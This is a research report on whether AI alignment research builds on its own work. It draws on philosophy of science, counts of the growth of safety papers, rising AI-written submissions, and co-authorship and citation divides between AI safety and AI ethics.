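# Keeping alignment research cumulative as its literature grows

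## What it takes for a field to build on its own work

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals, and respect the limits, that people intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, distinguish it by its focus on what systems aim at more than on what they can do. Researchers present papers at machine-learning conferences and post preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) on arXiv, and AI companies publish reports on their own models. Much of the thinking appears only on the Alignment Forum, which opened online in 2018 and has no formal peer review. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, also list talks, half-public manuscripts and instant messages. They think researchers chose these channels for speed, and that this makes it hard for newcomers to find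 their way around a young field that has no unifying framework.

Whether such a field can build on its own results depends on what "build on" means. This report calls a field cumulative if it passes three tests:

- Later work reuses earlier results. Someone who starts on a problem can take over an existing method, dataset or finding instead of beginning again.
- Researchers find wrong results and drop them, so that a mistaken claim stops serving as support for new work.
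- A newcomer can find out where a question stands, in reasonable time and without knowing whom to ask.

A field can pass one test and fail another. For example, researchers may reuse a result for years before anyone notices it is wrong, or someone may refute a result in a discussion thread that newcomers never find.

### Kuhn and Bird on scientific progress

The best-known account of why some fields fail to build on their own work comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes research in fields that have no paradigm, by which he meant a past achievement that a community accepts as the model for its further work. One of his examples is optics before Newton. Several schools disagreed about what light was, they shared no standard set of methods or of phenomena to explain, and each writer felt "forced to build his field anew from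 its foundations". They spent much of their writing arguing with rival schools. Kuhn considered these people scientists and accepted that they made discoveries, but he thought their discoveries did not add up to a science as we know it.

His account of electrical research shows how a field can leave that condition. In the early eighteenth century, most of the experimenters read each other's work, yet they held almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One school thought electricity was a fluid, so several of its members tried to bottle it, which produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then won over most of the profession, although his theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. After that, electricians could leave first principles to the textbooks and begin where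 the textbooks stopped. They could do this without agreeing on everything, and both camps in a years-long dispute over whether there was one electrical fluid or two went on using Franklin's results.

Kuhn doubted that people can achieve much by collecting facts before they agree on the fundamentals of their field. Almost none of the early catalogues of electrical effects mention that chaff, drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again. The compilers left the bounce out because it looked mechanical, and electricians recognised repulsion as an electrical effect only later. This seems an important warning for anyone who hopes to repair a divided literature by summarising it, because a reviewer cannot recover what the original researchers thought not worth recording. Kuhn also thought that natural scientists advance quickly partly because they can choose problems they expect to solve, while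 engineers and many doctors have to take the urgent ones. Alignment researchers seem closer to the doctors, since they often justify their choice of problem by its urgency.

On Kuhn's account, accumulation has limits even when a field has a paradigm. Solutions build up during what he called normal science, but when a revolution replaces the paradigm, the new one keeps only most of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, this is usually called "Kuhn-loss", and it can leave scientists without an explanation for something their predecessors thought they had explained.

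The philosopher Alexander Bird argues in *What is Scientific Progress?* (2007) that scientific progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. He counts a claim as knowledge only if it is true, scientists believe it, and the evidence justifies their belief, so a lucky guess adds nothing until someone finds evidence for it.

Bird and Kuhn disagree about whether progress requires truth. For Kuhn, a field progresses when it solves more problems, and its own practitioners decide what counts as a problem and as a solution. Dellsén recounts Bird's objection in *Scientific Progress*. The medieval scholar Nicole d'Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If he had adopted a theory that explained why, he would have solved a problem by his own standards, but Bird thinks it absurd to call that progress, since there was nothing to explain. An alignment equivalent would be a series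 of papers explaining an apparent behaviour of a language model that was really a fault in the test. Rowbottom (2010) disputes Bird's alternative in *What scientific progress is not*, replying that beliefs without justification can still be progressive and that false ones may promote progress.

The test about wrong results fits Bird's view, since a field that smoothly reuses false solutions should not pass. Kuhn explains why reuse is hard to achieve at all where researchers disagree about what a solution looks like. Neither quite supplies the newcomer test, and Bird's later work shows the gap. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, describes two of Bird's imaginary cases. Dr Q. makes a discovery and dies with the results hidden away. Dr N. publishes hers in a reputable journal, but after her death every living person forgets it. Bird holds that the scientific community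 knows what Dr N. found but not what Dr Q. found, because publication has made Dr N.'s discovery accessible. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that the community is merely in a position to know what Dr N. found. Povich defends Bird, partly by imagining an automated system that checks old papers and passes the sound results on to decision-makers.

Lackey's description seems more useful to a working researcher. A forgotten forum post may be part of the field's knowledge in Bird's sense and still not help a student who cannot find it. Dellsén comes closer to the newcomer's situation in a separate paper, *Scientific Progress: By-Whom or For-Whom?*, where he argues that progress depends on the state of mind of the people it is made for, rather than that of the scientists who make it.

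### Reviews, registries and replications

Researchers in a field without settled textbooks rely on other tools to keep track of results. Several of these tools are forms of synthesis, which combines many studies into one account of what is known about a question.

The oldest form is the *review article*, in which experts describe a literature as they see it. The survey by Ji and colleagues, for example, covers alignment from training methods to governance. The team wrote it with beginners in mind and set up a website of tutorials and reading lists to go with it. The form's weakness is that the experts choose what to include, and readers cannot easily tell what they left out.

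In a *systematic review*, reviewers set their rules for searching, selecting and judging studies before they start. For example, reviewers who want to know whether free school breakfasts improve attendance first write down which databases they will search, which studies will qualify and how they will grade each study's quality. Then they report on every study that qualifies, including those that found no effect.

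A *meta-analysis* also pools the results of separate studies into one estimate. In an invented example, three trials test a blood-pressure drug. Two have 100 patients each and find average drops of 10 and 4 points; the third has 800 patients and finds a drop of 5. If the analyst weights each trial by its number of patients, the pooled estimate is (100 × 10 + 100 × 4 + 800 × 5) / 1,000 = 5.4 points. A plain average of the three results would give 6.3, because it counts each small trial as much as the large one. Real analyses use more refined weights, but the principle is the same. Pooling works only if the trials measured the same effect in comparable ways.

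A *registry* is a public list in which researchers enter a study, ideally before they know the result. If a team registers a clinical trial and never publishes a paper, anyone can see that a result is missing. A *replication* repeats a study to see whether its result holds. For example, a second laboratory might train a new model by a published recipe and check whether it misbehaves in the same way. Registries and replications mainly help a field find its mistakes, while reviews mainly help newcomers.

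### One reader and a growing literature

A field that relies on its members' reading becomes harder to keep up with as it grows. Suppose a researcher can read 200 papers a year and the field publishes 200, so she reads everything. If output doubles three times, to 1,600 papers a year, and her pace stays the same, she reads only an eighth of them.

If the field now has eight times as many readers, they can divide the papers among themselves and still read every one, but no single reader will have an overview any longer. Somebody has to read two papers to notice that they contradict each other or that together they solve a problem. Among 1,600 papers there are 1,279,200 possible pairs. Eight readers with 200 different papers each cover 159,200 of those pairs, or about one in eight, so no single person has read both papers in the rest.

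Synthesis should restore a reader's overview of the field in the time she has for reading. If each review covers 40 papers and takes as long to read as five, then 40 reviews cover the year's output and fill all of that time. She has none left for original papers, so her overview depends entirely on whether the reviews are right.

The example also assumes that readers divide the papers evenly, but in practice they crowd around the same ones, and large-scale evidence suggests that the crowding gets worse as fields grow. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed about 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014, and 1.8 billion citations among them, from the Web of Science, a citation database that sorts papers into 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they compared the number of papers published with citation patterns.

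Chu and Evans expected a rapid flow of new papers to cause trouble for two reasons. First, overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, which pushes authors to present their work that way. Second, new ideas compete with each other. They compare this to sand falling on a pile. Grains that fall one at a time can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when sand pours down quickly, the small slides interfere with each other and none of them spreads.

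The citation patterns fit. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers collected 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. In the very largest fields the top papers lost no citations from one year to the next on average, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17%. The values that Chu and Evans fitted across subjects show the same pattern:

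| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% (papers from 1980) | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |
| Papers that are highly disruptive | 8.8% | 0.6% |

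They interpret the speed in the second row as a bad sign. In a small field, a paper becomes well known slowly as people find it in the references of other papers. In a large field, people rarely find papers this way, so a paper becomes famous at once or not at all.

Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. The most obvious is age, since fields usually get larger as they get older. When Chu and Evans adjust for age in the *Supplementary Information* to their paper, a tenfold rise in output adds 0.09 to the correlation between yearly rankings, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold rise would then add roughly 0.18, well short of the 0.49 gap in the table, so much of the raw difference probably comes from age and from differences between subjects. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations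 were about two percentage points more likely to go to a top paper. The effect is small, but it means new generations with different habits cannot be the whole explanation.

The rows on disruption are the weakest part of the evidence. A paper's disruption score is an average over later papers that cite it or the works in its reference list. Each later paper counts as +1 if it cites only the given paper, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the older works. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) shows that this measure is biased. Citation networks have grown denser and citing habits have changed, so scores can fall without any change in the ideas. The reuse test also requires papers that develop earlier work, so a low disruption score is a worry only if readers are ignoring better new ideas, and citations cannot show whether they are.

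That difficulty affects the whole study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) notes that citations show that a paper moved a community, but not that the community moved in the right direction. Chu and Evans themselves report that the most-cited article in molecular biology has been the same since 1982, yet hardly anyone would call that field stagnant. They concede that progress may happen in specialties smaller than the subjects they studied. Later papers still rely on the finding. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) uses it to explain why progress appears to slow as publications multiply, and *Below the Surface* (2026) repeats it but also lists recent fundamental advances in several fields, including artificial intelligence. Artificial intelligence is also one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, which stop in 2014.

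Alignment published some hundreds of articles a year when Kirchner and colleagues counted them in 2022, far fewer than the very large fields that Chu and Evans studied. Their study is therefore better evidence about where growth may lead than about where alignment stands. It suggests that a field cannot count on its best new work to gain attention without help. Chu and Evans would like a clearer hierarchy of journals, with the most prestigious giving space to less conventional work, and rewards for fewer and deeper papers.

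Alignment researchers and their critics hold five views on what, if anything, the field should do to build on its own work. Some think alignment is too young for its work to accumulate, because researchers have not yet agreed on what a solution would look like. Others think that open forums and volunteer digests already keep people well enough informed. Advocates of journals and shared standards of evidence want readers to be able to tell a checked result from a conjecture. Another group would have language models do the reading, since they can get through far more papers than any team of people. Opponents of this approach fear that researchers who know the literature only from machine summaries will lose the understanding they need to judge it.

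## How fast the alignment literature has grown

Which of these five views looks most sensible depends partly on how large the alignment literature is and how fast it is growing. Researchers have counted it several times, and for roughly the same years, the largest count of AI safety papers is about 200 times the smallest. Output doubles in under a year by one count and in nearly two and a half years by another. However, the counts all show that the literature has grown faster than AI research as a whole.

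### Counts up to 2022

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that output rose markedly from 2015, and that research on interpretability and explainable AI contributed most. Topics they saw as longer-term, such as reward hacking (a system earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers defined the reward) and whether people can safely interrupt a system, got less attention. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019, using keyword queries for eleven topics, including fairness, value alignment and reward hacking. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant.

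The queries were broad. More than 1,000 of the papers had the keyword "decision trees" and 929 had "fuzzy systems", and few alignment researchers would consider much of that work part of their literature. But Juric and colleagues warn that a lot of interesting work never reaches peer-reviewed outlets. Some of it appears only in blogs and their comments, which they think makes people more likely to reinvent each other's ideas.

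Kirchner and colleagues found fewer than 20 alignment articles a year on arXiv and the Alignment Forum in 2017, and over 400 by 2022. A twentyfold rise in five years is 4.3 doublings, so output doubled at least every 14 months. However, the Forum opened in 2018, so part of the rise reflects a new place to post.

Their arXiv figures also show how easily a collection method can distort a trend. The team had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and extended it by hand. In the resulting data, arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019 while Forum posts kept rising, and the team suspected they had missed recent papers. So they trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 arXiv papers they had collected from other papers that those 707 cited. Given one paper of each kind, it scored the alignment paper higher about three times in four.

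The team then ran the classifier on everything in arXiv's AI section and kept the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%. With this set, the decline disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers rose as fast as the number of Forum posts. The team chose the cutoff partly by looking at individual papers, and a classifier of this quality probably let in a fair number that do not belong, so the corrected trend seems more believable than the total.

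### Safety papers at the main conferences

Counting every paper at a fixed set of venues avoids relying on anyone's bibliography. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Based on title and abstract, the model assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

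| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Multiple of the year before | Safety papers if growth had been steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | 9 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 2.9 | 19 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 1.2 | 39 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 1.5 | 82 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 2.1 | 171 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 3.7 | 356 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 2.0 | 744 |
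| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The reader imagined earlier, who gets through 200 papers a year, could have read all of the 2023 safety papers by the summer, but only just over a quarter of the 2025 papers in the whole of 2025.

These figures leave out most of what alignment researchers write outside the conferences, such as workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. They leave out more of some topics than others. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers and alignment training for 457, but only nine concern control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its developers) and five concern model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them). The table is therefore better evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the size of the alignment field.

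Most of the growth comes from papers with no link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve had one. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this conclusion.

A language model that sees only an abstract will misfile some papers. Even if all nine papers in the 2019 row were mistakes, the model would have wrongly labelled 0.3% of the papers it read that year. The same rate in 2025 would account for about 41 of the 744. The rate could have risen since 2019, for instance if more abstracts of ordinary language-model papers now mention safety.

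### Is the growth exponential?

To get a doubling time from two counts, divide the later by the earlier, work out how many doublings that makes, and divide the elapsed time by the number of doublings. For the conference papers:

- 744 / 9 = 82.7
- log₂(82.7) = 6.37 doublings
- 72 months / 6.37 = 11.3 months

The estimate depends more on the choice of years than on the small base of nine papers in 2019. If the model had missed half of that year's papers and the true number was 18, there would be one fewer doubling and the doubling time would be 13.4 months. Safety papers doubled about every 15 months from 2019 to 2022, and about every nine months from 2022 to 2025.

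Under exponential growth, output rises by the same multiple every year. Going from 9 papers to 744 in six years would take a multiple of 2.09 each year, but the actual multiples ranged from 1.2 to 3.7. The last column of the table shows what steady growth would have produced. By 2023 the actual count had fallen well behind it, at 101 papers against 171, and it then caught up in a single year. Chance could explain some of the early unevenness, when counts were small, but hardly the rise from 101 to 370. It seems more accurate to say that safety was a very small topic until 2023, jumped in 2024, and has roughly doubled each year since. The timing of the jump is consistent with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 having drawn people in, but a count of papers can't establish that.

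The 2026 row excludes NeurIPS, so its 999 papers, only a third more than the 744 in 2025, should be compared with the 2025 figure for ICLR and ICML alone. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to the forum user root (2025) in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*. That leaves 6,959 accepted papers for the other two. The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers. If 6.1% of those 6,959 were about safety, the 2025 figure was about 423, and output at the two conferences grew 2.4-fold in a year. If the share was 5% or 7%, the growth was 2.9-fold or 2.1-fold. On any of these assumptions, the yearly doubling continued.

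Much of that growth came from the conferences getting larger. ICML accepted 3,260 papers in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*) and 6,552 in 2026 (ICML fact sheet, 2026). Across ICLR and ICML combined, the number of accepted papers rose by a factor of 1.72, while safety's share of them rose by a factor of only about 1.37.

The share of safety papers at machine-learning conferences has risen from 4.2% to 6.1% to 8.3% since 2024, or about two percentage points a year, which is closer to linear than exponential growth. If the share kept rising at that pace but the conferences stopped growing, the number of safety papers would take about four years to double. Anyone who extrapolates the 11-month doubling time is therefore relying mainly on the conferences continuing to grow.

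### Why the totals differ

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and that yearly output grew 312% in that time. The conference classification has 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023.

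Most of this 200-fold gap arises because the two counts cover different venues. ETO puts safety at about 2% of all AI research, which implies well over two million AI articles. The three conferences accepted 22,661 papers from 2019 to 2023, about a hundredth as many, and just under 1% of those were on safety. The two safety shares therefore differ only about twofold. Definitions could still matter more than that suggests, because ETO's definition might well put more than 2% of the conference papers under safety.

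That definition is very broad. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers research that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes work on explainability, unwanted bias, robustness to noisy data and the testing of deployed systems, whereas the conference classification puts explainability and fairness in other classes. But ETO's definition leaves out research agendas, and articles that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. Alignment researchers write a good deal of such work, especially on the Forum, so the 45,000 articles probably do not contain the whole alignment literature, even though they far outnumber it.

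At the other extreme, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* includes only work motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. One of its compilers called Dan Hendrycks's papers very borderline and thought he would now leave them out, because he expected that someone would have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. He did not doubt their quality. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, list Hendrycks among the most prolific authors in one of their five clusters of alignment research.

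The field's boundary can also move while the research stays the same. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped to develop RLHF, and it is now a standard step in building chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 arXiv papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to RLHF no longer being a safety topic. The 2025 figure is more than twice the number of safety papers at the three conferences that year, so whether RLHF papers are included could change the measured size and growth rate of the whole field.

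The difference between keyword searches and classifiers is harder to isolate, partly because they overlap. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by hand, wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to label a large training set for a classifier, so errors in the rules could carry over into the count of 45,000. ETO covers only work with an English title or abstract. The clearest evidence that method matters is still that Kirchner and colleagues went from 707 papers to 4,621 on a single site. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a more recent database, whose compiler was still looking for a good way to add forum and blog posts.

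As estimates of how much there is to read on alignment, ETO's total is far too high and the conference total is too low. The true figure is probably thousands of papers and posts a year, depending mainly on how much interpretability and robustness work the reader considers relevant.

### Growth compared with the rest of AI research

The doubling times in this table apply the same calculation to each source's figures.

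| Literature | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2025 | 83-fold | 11 months |
| Alignment articles on arXiv and the Forum | 2017–2022 | over 20-fold | under 14 months |
| Language-model research (ETO) | 2019–2024 | 9.9-fold | 18 months |
| Safety research, broadly defined (ETO) | 2018–2023 | 4.1-fold | 29 months |
| All papers at the three conferences | 2019–2025 | 4.5-fold | 33 months |
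| All AI research (ETO) | 2017–2022 | over 2-fold | under 5 years |

On ETO's broad measure, safety research grew faster than AI research in general but more slowly than research on language models. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives the figure for all AI research, and its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives the one for language models. The periods differ by a year, which slightly favours language models because output was heavy in 2024.

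The two measures of safety's share disagree. It rose from 0.3% to 8.3% at the conferences, but ETO puts it at about 2% for both 2017 to 2022 and 2018 to 2023. The disagreement may be partly one of timing, because a six-year average moves slowly and the conferences' steepest rise came in 2024, after ETO's data end. ETO does report an especially large increase in 2023. An earlier edition of its page, ETO's *AI safety*, gave 31,270 articles for 2017 to 2022. If ETO counted both periods in the same way, 2023 alone must have added at least 13,700, or about 30% of the 2018 to 2023 total.

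### How much of the growth is AI-written

Some of the newest papers may exist only because a language model can now produce a manuscript in an afternoon. The best evidence from within alignment comes from a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, with only seven months between the last two editions. Its programme chairs ran every submission through a detector from the company Pangram that splits a text into chunks and flags those that read as AI-written (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026, *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*).

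They found more AI-written text with each edition of the workshop. It was most common in rejected papers. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop chose as its best, had less than a quarter of their text flagged. The chairs rejected 59 submissions before review because they had nonsensical abstracts or blatantly fabricated references.

Solo papers, which tended to contain more AI-written text than average, rose from 9% of submissions (about 13 papers) to 24% (about 190). This increase accounts for roughly a quarter of the workshop's growth since 2024. Submissions with two or more authors rose more than fourfold, so people working alone with a chatbot cannot be the main explanation. AI tools may have let teams write more papers too, and Arditi and colleagues do not try to separate the two causes.

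AI-written text in machine learning submissions has recently risen steeply. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that Pangram analysed the 19,490 submissions to ICLR 2026 and found that 9% had more than half AI-written content. Removing all of them would hardly change the conference's growth. NeurIPS (2026) ran Pangram's detector on about 1,000 submissions per year to its datasets and evaluations track. The proportion with at least half their text flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. In the track for position papers, which argue for a view, it rose from 28.5% to 70.5%.

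The detector seems to produce few false positives. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predates ChatGPT had half its text flagged, and in a small test the detector did not flag proofreading or light copy-editing. But its scores depend on passage length. When the NeurIPS chairs used passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350, the share of position papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also found that the detector missed more AI-written text in shorter passages, so the true figure is uncertain.

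Some flagged papers would also probably have been published without AI writing, perhaps a few weeks later, because the researchers ran real experiments and had a model write them up. The flagged share is therefore closer to an upper limit on what AI writing has added than to an estimate of it.

Machine-written submissions can raise the number of accepted papers even if none of them are accepted, and detectors cannot pick up this indirect effect. ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025 and 24,661 in 2026, and it accepted about 27% both times. Suppose a conference with that acceptance rate gets 10,000 serious submissions and accepts 2,700. If another 5,000 worthless machine-written papers arrive and the rate stays the same, it accepts 4,050. Reviewers could reject every worthless paper, and the number of accepted papers would still rise by half because more of the serious ones would get in.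 This effect may explain some of the growth in accepted safety papers in 2026.

Reviewers accept some papers that read as machine-written. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) scored the abstracts of NeurIPS submissions with a different detector. Over four years the average score for accepted papers rose from 0.12 to 0.44, nearly as high as the 0.48 for the others. ICLR's organisers looked at the roughly 20% of 2026 submissions that had no author among the conference's reviewers. They rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. Many clearly involved poor or AI-generated content, but the organisers thought many others were excellent.

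AI-written text is more common in review papers, which are supposed to help readers keep up, than in other papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied Pangram's detector to computer science papers on arXiv. The share detected as AI-written rose from 7.4% in 2023 to 43.3% in 2025 among review papers, and from 2.7% to 23.3% among other papers. A second estimation method gave a smaller rise for reviews, from 12.9% to 28.2%, but their share was still well above that of other papers in every year.

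## How far the literature has split into separate groups

When a literature grows too large for any one researcher to read, researchers have to divide it among themselves. This specialisation is useful if each group takes results from the others when it needs them, but it becomes *fragmentation* if the groups seldom cite, read or work with each other.

Researchers can be divided by whom they write papers with, whom they cite, what terms they use, and where they publish. These divisions don't always coincide. For example, two teams that never share an author may still read all of each other's papers. Most of the evidence is about shared authorship, which is easy to count but is a poor measure of who reads whose work. Most of it also concerns the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics (research on discrimination, privacy and other harms that AI systems cause to people and groups), and much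 less is known about divisions within alignment.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) give the most detailed measurement of the split in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They classed authors the same way, based on all their papers together. Then they linked each pair of coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

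*Homophily* is the share of links in a network that join two members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller found that co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers had a homophily of 83.1%. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, groups of these sizes would produce about 51%.

They checked the result against two null models, which are randomised networks that show what to expect if field made no difference:

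- In the first, they kept the network as it was and dealt out the safety and ethics labels at random. This rules out the possibility that the sizes of the groups and the shape of the network produce the 83.1% by themselves.
- In the second, they kept each author's number of co-authors but randomised who those co-authors were. This rules out the possibility that a few people with very many collaborators explain it.

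The real network was more divided than almost all of the random ones. But 51% of the 4,564 authors are mixed, more than the safety authors (27%) and the ethics authors (22%) put together. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, and they don't explain how they counted mixed authors. Their other figures help to work it out. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% join two safety researchers, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. So for every link between the fields there are:

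- 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 safety–safety links
- 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 ethics–ethics links
- which gives a homophily of (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

The match means that the calculation contains only two groups, but Roytburg and Miller can't have formed them by dropping the mixed authors. They define a pure safety author as someone who has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author as someone who has written only pure ethics papers, so two such people can't have written a paper together. Without mixed authors, homophily would therefore be 100%. Presumably they assigned each mixed author to the field that author leaned towards, in which case about half of the people counted in the 83.1% figure have used the vocabulary of both fields.

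Sharing a paper also pushes two authors towards the same label. Suppose everyone writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author is labelled by the field of most of her papers. Two people who share one paper will then have the same label 62.5% of the time, even though nobody prefers either field. The 51% baseline is too low because it comes from randomly assigned labels, which don't depend on the papers and so don't capture this effect.

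Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking two papers if they share an author. Each paper's label depends only on its own keywords, so the problem doesn't arise. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, against about 50% by chance. They attribute the lower figure to a few authors who bridge the two fields, but it seems the more trustworthy of the two. The division it shows is real but may not be unusual, because most researchers return to subjects they have written about before, and Roytburg and Miller don't compare safety and ethics with any other pair of subjects.

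The keywords are a weak point in both networks. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase can cause a safety paper to be classed as mixed. In a test on 225 papers with known labels, the false positive rate was 41% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which side a paper was on. Random labelling errors tend to make two groups look more mixed than they are, so better labels might well show a sharper division.

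Their other well-known figure is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. That is how the abstract puts it, but the results behind it concern authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected people:

| Chains that run through | Real network | Random labels | Random co-authors |
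|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

If the labels were assigned at random, the top 5% would still be on 86.4% of the chains. Well-connected people are on most chains between any two groups in this network, so we can learn very little from the figure about safety and ethics in particular.

The pattern is the same for distance. Paths of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, fewer than the 21.5% expected with random labels. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected that closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

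There is less evidence on divisions within AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students found that the leading AI companies keep largely to themselves, that universities are the most central, and that a small group of researchers with several affiliations holds the network together. The sample is small, and the students were still asking readers to check the data.

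Kirchner and colleagues offer some evidence against a split, at least as of 2022. They sorted alignment articles into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and some of the most prolific authors appear in more than one cluster. Stuart Armstrong is among the top five authors in four of the clusters, and Paul Christiano in two.

### Who cites whom

Citations would be better evidence than shared authorship that groups within alignment read each other's work. There seems to be no published study comparing how often these groups cite each other with what their sizes would predict. The study that classified the 2026 conference papers suggests a citation analysis as future work.

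Methods for measuring such a split already exist. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) describes two standard ones: *bibliographic coupling*, which relates two papers if they cite the same works, and *co-citation*, which relates two works if later papers cite them together. Applying them to alignment would take some effort, because forum posts mostly link to earlier work in the running text, and citation databases may miss those links.

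The closest substitute is Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which studies references between safety and ethics. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 research labs and individual researchers. Using a language model to analyze the full texts, they found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Most of the rest mention it only in passing.

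The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled a paper "disengaged" if it scored below 3 on both, and 95.4% of papers did. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score shows only that the discussion is absent. Some papers may have no reason to include it, such as a safety paper on a new way to train a reward model or an ethics paper on hiring algorithms.

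The scores are also fairly uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, agreement was at first only moderate (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where those reasons convinced them. The share of papers that never refer to the other field is simpler to measure and probably more reliable.

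A map of science based on citations gives a rough picture of divisions inside safety. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had built by grouping papers according to their citation links. They searched it for clusters on three subjects and found eight, with 15,197 papers in total:

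| Subject | Clusters | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (systems that fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) | 3 | 6,154 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 |
| Reward learning (systems that infer from people what they should aim at) | 3 | 4,039 |

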